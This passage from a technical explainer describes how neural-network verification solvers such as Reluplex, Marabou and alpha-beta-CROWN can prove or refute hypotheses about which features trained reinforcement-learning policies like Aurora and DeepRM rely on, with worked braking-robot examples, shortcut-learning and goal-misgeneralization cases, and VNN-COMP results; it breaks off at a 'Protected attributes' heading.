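# Solver queries as a probe of what a trained policy learned

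## Trained policies, shortcuts and questions put to a solver

Reinforcement learning trains a program by reward. The program acts in an environment, such as a video game or a computer network, and after each action receives a number that records how well things went. Training adjusts the program to increase the total of these numbers. The result is a policy, a function that maps an observed state to an action and is usually a neural network. A policy can earn a high reward while following a rule its designers did not intend, and the reward alone does not reveal this. One way to look for such rules is to put questions to a solver, a program that either finds an input satisfying a set of constraints or proves that none exists. Engineers mostly use solvers to prove that a network is safe, but they can also use them to help find out what the network learned.

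### Policies, features and reward

Aurora, a policy that controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet, is a running example in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021). Its input is 30 numbers, called features, with three for each of the last ten changes of sending rate. The three are the trend in packet delay, the ratio of the average delay to the lowest delay so far, and the ratio of the rate at which packets leave to the rate at which they arrive. This last ratio is 1 on a clear network and higher on a congested one. The output is a single number, where positive means send faster, negative means send slower, and zero means keep the current rate.

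Aurora has one hidden layer of 48 neurons between its input and output. It is a ReLU network, so it computes its output using two kinds of step. In a weighted-sum step, each neuron multiplies the values of the previous layer by fixed weights, then adds the results and a constant. In a ReLU step (for "rectified linear unit"), each value x becomes max(0, x), so negative numbers become zero and the rest stay the same. Amir and colleagues give an example of a toy network with two inputs. For the input (1, 3), the first weighted sums are 18 and −3, the ReLU step turns these into 18 and 0, and a final weighted sum gives the output, 54.

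Training sets the weights and constants. At each time step t, the policy's action earns a reward r_t, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total of γ^t · r_t over all steps. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so later rewards count for less. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe this as a search over the space of policies for one that earns high reward. This description is useful because many policies may earn high reward, and the reward does not determine which one the search finds.

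### Why a training score cannot separate two rules

A policy affects its score only through the actions it takes in the states it meets. Two policies that choose the same action in every state that comes up in training therefore get the same score, apart from luck in the environment, even if they would act differently elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains that two settings of a model's weights can both do well on the training data and differ on later data. Which setting one gets depends on the model's inductive biases, roughly its built-in leanings towards some solutions, and on accidents such as its random starting weights.

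In a toy example outside reinforcement learning, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star was at the top right or bottom left of its picture, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by location. Testing on new pictures made the same way can't show which rule the network learned, because all three rules classify them correctly. When the stars and moons appeared in other places, accuracy fell to chance, so the network had learned location.

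Trained policies can learn the same kind of shortcut in the video game Pong. The opponent's paddle follows the ball with a small delay, and their vertical positions have a correlation above 99%. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found a policy that positioned its own paddle mainly by the opponent's paddle. When they made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, the scores of this policy and of ordinary deep networks fell to the level of random play. Importance maps, which mark the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output, had not revealed this reliance, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles.

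*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a neater demonstration. Its Pong policy was a short, readable program, and one of the program's six conditional tests used the opponent's vertical position. The researchers replaced that position with the ball's. The edited program performed equivalently to the original in the ordinary game. In a variant where the opponent stands still after returning the ball, it avoided the original's drop in performance.

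Even an exact comparison of behaviour in training can miss such differences, just as scores can. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 networks to imitate the same optimal driver of a simulated taxi, rather than to earn reward, changing only the random starting point. They then compared the networks' behaviour exactly with a model checker, a program that works through every state a policy can reach. On the original task of five jobs, 82 networks were certain to finish and behaved identically, visiting the same states and taking the same actions. The researchers then lengthened the task to seven jobs for five of these 82 networks, and the probability of finishing ranged from 0 for two of them to 1 for another.

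It is harder to establish how common shortcuts are in trained policies. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested policies on altered Atari games, most of them made easier, such as a road-crossing game in which the cars stand still. On 15 alterations, people improved on 13 and got worse on two. IMPALA, the deep-learning method whose performance dropped least, still lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15. The team had picked these 15 partly because most policies did badly on them, so the figure does not estimate how often policies fail. But every method also did worse on a wider set of about 30 alterations, which suggests that the Pong example is not an isolated case. A drop in score does not show which feature the policy was relying on.

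Statisticians call the general problem underspecification. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) draws on the earlier argument that stress tests are needed to choose between models that perform equally well on held-out data. It formalizes the smallest test needed to choose between two candidates. Someone still has to find that test, which may involve a part of the input range that nobody thought to try.

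### Shortcuts, ignored features and goals

A shortcut is a decision rule that works in training because of a correlation that may not hold elsewhere. For example, an image classifier uses a shortcut if it labels an image "cow" whenever it detects grass.

An ignored feature is one whose value never changes the policy's action anywhere in the input domain, the set of inputs the query covers. For example, a job scheduler ignores machine load if changing the load while holding the other features fixed never changes its choice. Ignoring a feature may be a symptom of a shortcut, but it may also be correct, as when a Pong policy ignores the colour of the ball, which doesn't affect play.

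Goal misgeneralization occurs when a policy stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The best known involves a coin at the end of a game level. In another, they trained a simulated mouse in mazes with cheese always in the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still navigated to the corner.

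A failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the policy remains competent. Shah and colleagues describe a policy trained to visit coloured spheres in the right order, alongside a partner that already knew the order. When paired with a partner that visits them in a wrong order, the policy follows it skilfully and accumulates negative reward, which is goal misgeneralization. When its view is flipped upside down, the policy gets stuck, which is a loss of capability. The Pong case is debatable by this standard. Delfosse and colleagues call it goal misalignment, but the policy plays at random level once the opponent disappears, which shows little competence at anything, so "shortcut" seems the safer word.

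Goal misgeneralization also differs from goal misspecification, in which the designers reward the wrong thing. Bengio and colleagues stress that goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward is exactly right, and they describe it as a mismatch in the system's internal representation of its goal. Shah and colleagues don't require the model to represent any goal internally. They count behaviour as consistent with a goal if it does well at that goal in the setting in question, and several goals can be consistent with the same behaviour. Their definition suits solver queries about a policy's behaviour better, because these queries concern only inputs and outputs.

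*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) defines when training gives no signal against a wrong goal. For example, the true goal might be to reach the cheese and the proxy goal to reach the corner. A maze is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, so training in that maze can't penalize a policy for pursuing the proxy optimally. Adding a few distinguishing mazes may not help. If the total reward per maze lies between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of the training mazes are distinguishing, a policy that pursues the proxy optimally everywhere falls short of the best possible average reward by at most α. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best, this policy is acceptable whenever α is no larger than ε. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but doesn't give its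 probability.

### What a solver query is

A solver query about a network N has an input condition P, which defines the input domain, and an output condition Q, which defines a set of outputs. The question is whether P(x) and Q(N(x)) both hold for some input x.

SAT, short for "satisfiable", means the solver has found such an x, which it returns. UNSAT means the solver has proved that none exists. The proof covers every input in the domain, including those nobody would have thought to test. Solvers manage this by reasoning about whole regions of inputs at once.

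Suppose someone believes that the toy network's output is always greater than 5. To check this, Amir and colleagues let P allow every input and have Q require an output of at most 5. The answer is SAT because, for example, the input (0, −1) gives an output of 0, so the belief is false.

Q here states the opposite of the desired property, as is usual. A designer wants to know that *every* input in the domain gives a good output, while a solver looks for *one* input that meets the conditions. Every output is good exactly when no input gives a bad one, so the designer writes the bad outputs into Q and hopes for UNSAT. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes the aim of verification in these terms. If the answer is SAT, the returned input is a counterexample to the property. If Q described the good outputs instead, SAT would show only that at least one input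 gives a good output.

The inequality in a solver query is easy to write backwards. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead, whose policy computes scores y0, y1 and y2 for going forward, left and right. The survey defines the output condition Q as encoding the unsafe case. Here that means forward scores at least as high as left and right, so Q should be y0 ≥ max(y1, y2). The survey instead prints max(y1, y2) > y0, which is the safe case.

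A natural query for Aurora is whether the policy can ever slow down on an excellent network. P requires that, for each of the last ten steps, the delay trend is within a small ε of zero, the delay ratio is between 1 and 1 + ε, and the sending ratio is 1. Q requires a negative output. The query is SAT, so Aurora can slow down even on an excellent network.

### Certifying a policy and probing it

Marzari and colleagues present verification mainly as a way to certify a trained policy before deployment. In that use, an UNSAT answer serves as the certificate and a SAT answer indicates a fault to repair, although their survey does recommend solvers that return counterexamples for debugging.

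Someone who wants to know what rule a policy follows can run the same solver with a different sort of Q. It need not describe anything dangerous. It describes what would be the case if a guess about the rule were wrong. UNSAT then proves the guess for the whole domain, and SAT refutes it and supplies an input where it fails. (If the solver runs out of time, one has learned nothing about the guess.)

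DeepRM is a policy that decides which waiting job a computer cluster should start next. Earlier checks tested it at particular levels of load. When the cluster was empty and the queue held small jobs, DeepRM never ranked waiting as the best action, as its users would want. When no resources were left, it should have ranked waiting first but sometimes didn't. Amir and colleagues then let the load take any value, filled the queue with identical jobs, and used the solver to check whether DeepRM always prefers starting job number 2 to waiting. The solver returned UNSAT when asked for an exception, which means that it always does. This preference explains both earlier results, so DeepRM's good behavior on the empty cluster was no evidence that it had noticed the free capacity. A SAT answer would also have been useful, because it would have given a load at which DeepRM ranks waiting at least as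 high as job 2.

The result compares only two actions, with queues of identical jobs, and leaves open whether load affects DeepRM's other choices. But it is about the rule the policy follows, unlike a list of passed and failed safety checks. For any trained policy, one can similarly ask which features affect its actions, what rule leads from those features to an action, and what the answers indicate about the policy's goal, if it has one.

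## How a solver answers a question about every input

An UNSAT answer usually covers infinitely many inputs, so a solver can't reach it by running the policy on each one. The solver's method is easiest to see on a policy small enough to check by hand.

### A braking policy with two neurons

Imagine a robot with two input features. Obstacle nearness, x1, runs from 0 (nothing in sight) to 1 (touching). Floor colour, x2, is a number on some colour scale. The policy has two hidden neurons, h1 and h2, and one output:

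- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x2)
- output = h1 − h2

The robot brakes if the output is at least 0.5. Its designers want it to brake whenever x1 is at least 0.6, so they look for an exception. P requires x1 to lie between 0.6 and 1, and Q requires an output below 0.5.

P also needs a range for the floor colour. Suppose every floor in training had a colour between 0 and 1. Then x1 + x2 and x2 are never negative, so the ReLUs change nothing, and the output is (x1 + x2) − x2 = x1, which is at least 0.6. The solver therefore returns UNSAT, which means the robot always brakes in time on these floors.

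Now let x2 range from −1 to 1. For the input (0.6, −0.4), h1 is 0.2 and h2 is 0, so the output is 0.2 and the robot doesn't brake. The answer is SAT. The two queries differ only in their input domain. h2 subtracts exactly what a positive colour adds to h1, but it stays at zero for negative colours, so nothing offsets the amount they take away from h1.

### Splitting into cases

A ReLU is active when it passes on a sum of zero or more, and inactive when it replaces a sum of zero or less with 0. (A sum of exactly zero fits both descriptions.) Once every ReLU has a fixed state, the whole network is a linear function of its inputs. Two ReLUs give four cases, shown here for x1 between 0.6 and 1 and x2 between −1 and 1:

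| h1 | h2 | Constraints the case adds | Output | Lowest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x2 ≥ 0 | x1 | 0.6 |
| active | inactive | x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 0 |
| inactive | active | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x2 ≥ 0 | −x2 | no such input |
| inactive | inactive | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x2 ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row is a linear program, the problem of finding the lowest (or highest) value of a linear expression under linear constraints. Software for solving linear programs is old and fast, and it works from the constraints themselves rather than from sample points. If the lowest output in every row is 0.5 or more, the query is UNSAT. If the output in some row goes lower, the software also returns an input that produces the lower output. With x2 restricted to the range 0 to 1, the only remaining inputs are in the top row or on its edge at x2 = 0, and the output never goes below 0.6.

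This method is exact, but each ReLU doubles the number of cases, so n ReLUs give 2^n cases. Aurora, the internet policy with 48 hidden neurons, would need about 281 trillion cases. Practical solvers are therefore designed mainly to reduce the number of cases they check.

### Bounds first, splits where needed

Bound propagation passes a whole range of inputs through the network at once. For x1 between 0.6 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 1, the sum x1 + x2 lies between 0.6 and 2, and x2 lies between 0 and 1. Both ReLUs are active throughout the domain, so bound propagation rules out three of the four cases without any linear programming.

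The simplest version keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron, which would not be enough at the next step. With h1 between 0.6 and 2 and h2 between 0 and 1, it bounds the output between −0.4 and 2, which doesn't rule out a failure to brake. The −0.4 combines the lowest h1, which requires x2 to be 0, with the highest h2, which requires x2 to be 1, and x2 can't be both. A better version expresses each neuron as a formula in the inputs. With h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x2, the colour x2 cancels and the output is x1.

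A ReLU that can go either way has no single linear formula, but two straight lines can enclose it. On the wider domain, where x2 runs from −1 to 1, h2 never exceeds (x2 + 1)/2. Likewise h1 is never less than α(x1 + x2), for any slope α between 0 and 1. The output is therefore at least

α(x1 + x2) − (x2 + 1)/2.

The lowest value of this expression is −0.4 with α = 1 and −1 with α = 0. With α = 1/2 the colour cancels again, leaving (x1 − 1)/2, which is never below −0.2. That is the best bound any slope gives, but it is still below the true lowest output of 0.

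*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, treats such methods as abstract interpretation, in which one evaluation of the network on an infinite set of inputs yields a set containing every possible output. If no output in this set satisfies Q, the query is UNSAT. Because the set may also contain outputs that never occur, finding one that satisfies Q leaves the query undecided.

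Branch and bound handles that situation. Suppose the designers want to know whether the output can fall below −0.1 on the wider domain. The bound of −0.2 doesn't rule this out, so the solver splits on one neuron, such as h2. In the branch where x2 ≥ 0, both ReLUs are active and the output is x1, which is at least 0.6. In the branch where x2 ≤ 0, h2 is 0 and the output is h1, which is never negative. The output stays above −0.1 in both branches, so the query is UNSAT after one split, without the solver having to check all four cases.

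For the braking query, the lower bound on the output in the branch with x2 ≤ 0 is 0, so the solver can't rule out a value below 0.5. It can then run the network itself at a point where the bound is lowest, such as (0.6, −1). The output there is 0, so the point is a counterexample. If the output had been at least 0.5, the solver would have split again. It can also split the range of an input instead of a neuron, which tends to work well when a policy has only a few inputs.

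### Why the cost can grow exponentially

No known method avoids the exponential growth in every case. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that solver queries about ReLU networks are NP-complete when P and Q are lists of linear constraints. A proposed answer is easy to check by running the network on it. But finding one is at least as hard as any other problem whose answers are easy to check, and every known method for the hardest of those problems takes exponential time in the worst case.

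The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle has true-or-false variables and a list of n clauses, each of the form "a or b or not c", and the task is to make every clause true. In the network, each variable is an input that should be 0 or 1, and "not c" is 1 − c. Each clause becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − (sum of its three terms)),

which is 1 if at least one term is 1 and 0 if all three are 0. The output adds up the clauses, and Q requires the total to be n. Some input meets this condition exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast solver for all network queries would also be a fast solver for 3-SAT.

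One step of the published proof needs a repair, though the theorem still holds. Network inputs are real numbers, so the construction must also keep each one at or near 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues try to do this by requiring, for a small ε, that ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) lie between 0 and ε. An input of 0.5 passes this test, because both terms are then 0. Requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) to equal 0 works, because that expression equals x up to one half and 1 − x above it.

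Puzzles of this kind now serve as test cases at VNN-COMP, an annual competition between solvers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 networks built from random 3-SAT puzzles, half of them solvable, with 2 to 100 variables. Four solvers got all 100 right. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so it is of little use for predicting how long a particular query on a particular policy will take.

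### Reluplex, Marabou and alpha-beta-CROWN

Reluplex, the solver Katz and colleagues introduced, extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear programs. Simplex starts with a trial value for every variable and repairs violated constraints one at a time. Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, one for the incoming sum and one for the outgoing value, and temporarily allows the outgoing value to differ from the ReLU of the incoming sum.

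The braking query on the wider domain shows how this can avoid splitting:

1. Start with x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0. The sum coming into h1 is 0.6.
2. The output must be below 0.5, so set it to 0.4. Since h2 is 0, the value of h1 must also be 0.4.
3. The incoming sum of h1 (0.6) now disagrees with its outgoing value (0.4). Lower the sum to 0.4.
4. That sum is x1 + x2, and x1 can't go below 0.6, so x2 moves to −0.2. This leaves h2 at 0, and every constraint holds.

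The solver returns SAT with the input (0.6, −0.2), without any case splits. Reluplex splits on a ReLU only after repairing it five times. It also tightens bounds as it runs, and Katz and colleagues often saw that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds determined whether each remaining ReLU was active or inactive.

The main test of the solver Reluplex was ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It consists of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs. Each network's five inputs describe the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft, and its five outputs score the possible advisories, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". Reluplex solved each of eight simple satisfiable queries in 2 to 93 seconds. The general-purpose solvers Z3 and CVC4 solved none of them within four hours.

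Proofs took much longer. One property limits the score of "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the networks in about four and a half days, using about 1.5 million splits, far fewer than 2^300, and timed out on the other four. Another query found an input on which a network's output contradicted the lookup table it was trained on, confirming a discrepancy already seen in simulation.

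According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), the later solver Marabou started as a new implementation of Reluplex. It has its own engine for linear programs and accepts linear constraints on a network's inputs and outputs. Researchers have used it as a component of larger tools, including one, described below, for planning policies.

Alpha-beta-CROWN relies mainly on bounds. The "alpha" refers to slopes like the α above, which the solver adjusts by gradient ascent to tighten its bounds. The "beta" refers to further adjustable numbers that carry the effect of each split into the bounds. Earlier solvers had to solve a linear program in every branch to account fully for the splits. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) reported running up to a thousand times as fast as branch and bound with linear programs. Bound calculations also suit graphics processors, which can work on many branches at once. Alpha-beta-CROWN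 won VNN-COMP in 2021 and again in 2026.

### Trying every input

If a policy has few enough possible inputs, running it on all of them is much simpler than using a solver. For the braking policy with both features rounded to two decimals, the query covers 41 values of nearness and 201 of colour, or 8,241 inputs, which most computers could run in a fraction of a second.

Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, made it possible to run a collision-avoidance network on every input it can receive. They put a rounding step in front of the network, so that it only receives values from a fixed grid. Distance can take 32 values, each of two angles 41, and each of two speeds 4, which makes 860,672 combinations. Running their larger network, with 700 hidden neurons, on every combination took 0.87 seconds on one processor core. After that,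 checking any property of a single decision only requires searching the results.

They also timed one property whose input domain contains only 60 grid points. Enumerating them took 0.002 seconds for both networks. ReluVal, a solver that reasons about continuous ranges, took 0.6 seconds for the smaller network and 171 seconds for the larger. The comparison covers only one property and one older solver, but the reason for the gap is general. The number of inputs to try doesn't depend on the size of the network, while a solver's search may grow steeply with it.

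The proof applies only to the network with the rounding step, so the deployed system has to keep that step, which added about 2% to the running time. A check on grid points alone would prove nothing about the values between them.

Enumeration becomes impractical as the number of features rises. Ten values for each of Aurora's 30 features would give 10^30 inputs. At two million inputs per second, roughly the speed Jia and Rinard reached with their smaller network, checking them all would take over 10^16 years. For a policy with five coarse inputs, though, there is little reason to use a more complex method.

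### Questions about many steps

The queries so far each concern one decision, but whether a robot ever gets too close to an obstacle depends on a series of decisions, each of which affects the next input. Amir and colleagues describe such a system by its states, its initial states and a transition relation, which contains a pair of states (s, s′) if the environment can move from s to s′ after the policy acts in s. For Aurora, a state contains the most recent observations, and each step drops the oldest one and adds a new one.

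To cover k decisions, a query unrolls the system into k copies of the network, with constraints that link each copy's output to the next copy's input. The copies have the same weights, but each has its own ReLUs, because a ReLU may be active in one step and inactive in another. Ten decisions by Aurora therefore involve 480 ReLUs. Bounded model checking uses such a query to look for a path of at most k steps from an initial state to a bad one.

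Suppose the braking robot moves by these rules:

- With the brakes off, nearness rises by at most 0.1 per step. With the brakes on, it stays the same.
- An order to brake takes effect one step late.
- Each run starts with the brakes off and a nearness of at most 0.3.
- A state is bad if nearness is 0.7 or more.

If floor colours can be anywhere from −1 to 1, a floor of colour −1 keeps the output at 0, so the robot never brakes and can reach 0.7 in four steps. Bounded model checking with k = 4 finds this run. With k = 3 it returns UNSAT, which is correct for three steps but does not rule out reaching 0.7 on the fourth.

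If colours stay between 0 and 1, the robot is safe for ever, but bounded model checking can't prove that, whatever the value of k. A method called k-induction can. It has two parts:

- **The base case.** Does a run from an initial state contain a bad state among its first k states?
- **The induction step.** Is there a path of k good states, starting anywhere at all, that leads directly to a bad one?

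If both answers are UNSAT, no run contains a bad state. The earliest bad state would have to come either within the first k states or immediately after k good ones, and the two answers rule out both cases.

For the robot, k = 1 isn't enough. The base case holds, but the induction step returns SAT because a nearness of 0.65 with the brakes off is a good state, and the next nearness can be 0.75. No actual run reaches the first of these states. After the start, the brakes are off only if nearness was below 0.5 one step earlier, so nearness is now below 0.6. With k = 2, the query includes that earlier step, and the induction step returns UNSAT. In general, a SAT answer to the induction step may come from a path that no run can reach. One then tries a larger k, which requires more copies of the network.

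The same idea works for properties about what must eventually happen. The solver looks for k consecutive states that all lack the desired property. If none exist, a desired state occurs at least once in every k steps. Amir and colleagues give the example that Aurora should eventually raise its sending rate if network conditions remain excellent. Their earlier tool had only bounded model checking, so in most cases it could find violations but not prove their absence. With k-induction, they proved properties of Aurora, of the job scheduler DeepRM, and of Pensieve, which chooses the quality of streamed video.

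One can also reduce the number of states by grouping them. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) does this for policies that solve planning problems, such as sliding-tile puzzles and a race-track game. The method starts from a list of simple conditions on the state, such as x ≥ y, and groups states that agree on every condition. It then works out which groups the policy can move between. For example, an action that lowers x by 1 can lead from the group x ≥ y to the group x < y, as it does from x = y = 1. That move counts only if the policy chooses the action in at least one state where it has this effect, and each such check is a solver query about the network.

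The variables in these problems are whole numbers, but Marabou works with real numbers, so Vinzent and colleagues first run it without the whole-number requirement. If there is no real solution, there is no whole-number solution. If Marabou returns a value like 2.5 for a variable, they split the query into two, one requiring the variable to be at most 2 and the other at least 3, and continue.

The policy is safe if it can't reach any group that contains an unsafe state. If it can reach such a group, the result is inconclusive, because the path between groups may not match any path between individual states.

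Vinzent and colleagues compared this with listing every state the policy can reach and with checking runs of bounded length. Their method could outperform both, but only after they added shortcuts like the one with Marabou. The success of grouping here doesn't conflict with Jia and Rinard's result, because Jia and Rinard enumerated the inputs to one decision on a coarse grid. In planning, the list must cover every state that any run can visit, and one group can stand for a huge number of those states. The grouping method also requires more of its users. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) points out that it needs a formal model of the problem and access to the network's weights, and that people have to supply the conditions by hand.

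### What solvers can handle now

Before Reluplex, specialized tools could handle networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. A year after Reluplex, *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) judged that no solver its authors knew of could handle a driving policy with three layers of 600 neurons. In 2021, according to Jia and Rinard, a leading solver still needed 1.7 hours to check one ACAS Xu property on which Reluplex had timed out.

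The field has grown quickly since then. Eight teams entered VNN-COMP in 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report, and the 2026 edition had 13 solvers. Second place in 2026 went to Vibecheck, which two researchers produced in two months with an AI coding agent, and which gave no answer that the organizers judged wrong. These are some of the 2026 results for the winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, under time limits set for each query:

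| Test set | Parameters per network | Inputs that vary | Queries solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
| Networks for computer systems, including video streaming | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 of 194 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | up to about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |
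| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The time limit for ACAS Xu was 116 seconds per query, and two other solvers also answered all 186 queries. Solvers now routinely answer the queries that Reluplex could not answer in 2017.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved every query about VGG-16 but only about three-fifths of those about the transformers, even though VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters. Difficulty depends more on how many neurons remain undecided over the input domain and how tightly simple bounds can enclose them. The VGG-16 queries allow small changes to the pixels of one picture, which leave many neurons in the same state.

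Queries about what a policy learned are usually wider. To find out whether floor colour affects braking, one has to let the colour run over its whole range, and perhaps let nearness do so as well. The ACAS Xu queries and the safety certificates are better guides to such work, because they cover large regions of the input space or, for the certificates, all of it. Those networks have at most a few hundred ReLUs or a few thousand parameters, and no more than six inputs. Aurora has more inputs, but it is a small network too. Small control policies are thus comfortably within reach, while wide queries about a policy that plays a game from raw pixels would be a much bigger undertaking. (A new standard format for queries, also introduced in 2026, lets one query refer to several networks, or to the same network twice, which is useful for testing whether a feature matters.)

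Some queries remain hard even for image classifiers designed to be easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe six such classifiers. With up to 1,000 seconds per query, alpha-beta-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 queries. Widening the network raised the share of timeouts from about 7% to 14% in one training setup, but made no difference in another that permitted a different size of change to the image.

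Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are harder for solvers because they contain nonlinear steps besides ReLUs. The two in the competition have only two or three layers, and their designers simplified them for verification. One solver, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, compared with the winner's 123, but some of ACT's proofs may be wrong. It gave ten wrong answers on other test sets. A wrong UNSAT answer would probably go unnoticed on this one, because the alpha-beta-CROWN team, which proposed the test set, had removed most pictures with a known counterexample.

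The competition comes closest to language models with a set of 1,080 queries about sentences, and alpha-beta-CROWN solved all of them. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, but the queries cover only the small classifier, with about 4,000 parameters, that then sorts these lists into two classes.

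## Input features that a policy ignores

One way to start working out a policy's rule is to find which features affect its output. A policy ignores a feature if changing only that feature never changes the output. The queries so far have searched for one input at a time, but testing this requires searching for a pair of inputs that differ only in that feature, so the query has to contain two copies of the network.

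### The two-copy query

Take a policy π, an input domain D and a feature i. The query asks whether D contains two inputs x and x′ such that

- x and x′ have the same value for every feature except i, and
- π(x) ≠ π(x′).

An UNSAT result proves that the policy ignores feature i throughout D. If the solver returns SAT, it also gives two inputs that differ only in feature i and lead to different actions. The query uses two copies of the policy network with the same weights and the same inputs except for feature i, so for Aurora it involves 96 ReLUs and 31 inputs, compared with 48 and 30 for a single copy.

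The braking policy from the previous section computes ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x2), where x1 is nearness and x2 is floor colour, and brakes if the result is at least 0.5. We ask the solver whether two copies of the policy can act differently when they have the same nearness but different colours. If nearness and colour both lie between 0 and 1, both copies output x1, so they always act alike. The answer is therefore UNSAT, and the policy ignores colour over this range. Colour still has a weight of 1 into each hidden neuron, and one of those neurons has the colour as its value, so a network can carry information that its actions don't depend on.

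If floor colour can range from −1 to 1, the solver returns SAT because colour can change the robot's action. For example, at a nearness of 0.6, the robot brakes on a floor of colour 0 but not on one of colour −0.4. Any claim that the policy ignores floor colour must therefore specify the input domain.

Most policies have more than two actions and take the one with the highest score. In *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) write a separate query for each pair of actions, a and b, to test whether the first copy can score a highest while the second scores b highest. Together, these queries cover every way the copies can choose different actions. For an ignored feature, the order of the copies doesn't matter, so n actions need n(n − 1)/2 queries. The video streamer Pensieve, which has six bitrates, needs 15, and CMARS,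 a wireless resource allocator with 30 actions, needs 435.

Zangooei and colleagues use "at least as high as" in their queries, so an input on which actions a and b tie counts as a choice of either. This matters less for their queries, which mostly concern larger changes of action. But it would make an ignored-feature query useless, because both copies could receive the same tied input and still count as choosing differently. One remedy is to require the chosen action to lead by a small margin, though the query would then miss changes between nearly tied actions. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) adds a condition on the network's confidence, which could serve the same purpose. For a policy like Aurora, whose output is a number, the query instead needs a tolerance d, and tests whether the feature can change the output by more than d.

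Computer scientists call the two-copy construction self-composition. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) recounts that researchers in 2017 found that solvers couldn't verify robustness over a whole domain, which also requires comparing pairs of inputs. Later work on robustness and fairness showed that such verification had become feasible.

### Load and the DeepRM scheduler

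The DeepRM result from the first section shows how much a solver can prove about a feature with only one copy of the network, and how easily such a proof can be overstated. The cluster has 10 processor units and 10 memory units. The queue holds five jobs, and DeepRM scores six actions, one for starting each job and one for waiting. A small job needs one unit of each resource for one time step, and a large job needs the whole cluster for 20 steps.

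In *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) found two counterexamples in which DeepRM fails to wait when the cluster is full, one with five small jobs in the queue and one with five large jobs. These two cases alone don't show whether DeepRM makes this mistake rarely or all the time.

Amir and colleagues later proved that job 2 outranks waiting at any load, which answers that question. The proof took a few seconds and covers queues of five small jobs and queues of five large ones. It lets every load input take any value from 0 to 1, including combinations that no real cluster would produce. An UNSAT answer still holds for real loads because it covers every combination, but a SAT answer might have depended on an impossible one.

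So the earlier counterexamples were typical. With a full cluster and a queue of five identical jobs, DeepRM never waits.

The proof shows that load never makes DeepRM choose to wait in this domain, but it doesn't show that DeepRM ignores load. Job 4 might outrank job 2 at some loads and not at others. That wouldn't matter in practice when the jobs are identical, but the query doesn't cover mixed queues, where load might affect which job starts first or even make DeepRM wait. Amir and colleagues go slightly beyond the proof when they describe DeepRM as biased towards scheduling job 2, since the query never compares job 2 with the other jobs. To prove that DeepRM ignores load, one would give two copies of the network the same queue and different loads, and the solver would have to return UNSAT for all 15 pairs of actions.

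The finding is also specific to particular trained networks. Eliyahu and colleagues trained a variant of DeepRM that makes deterministic choices, and warn that more training or different data could change their results.

### Protected attributes

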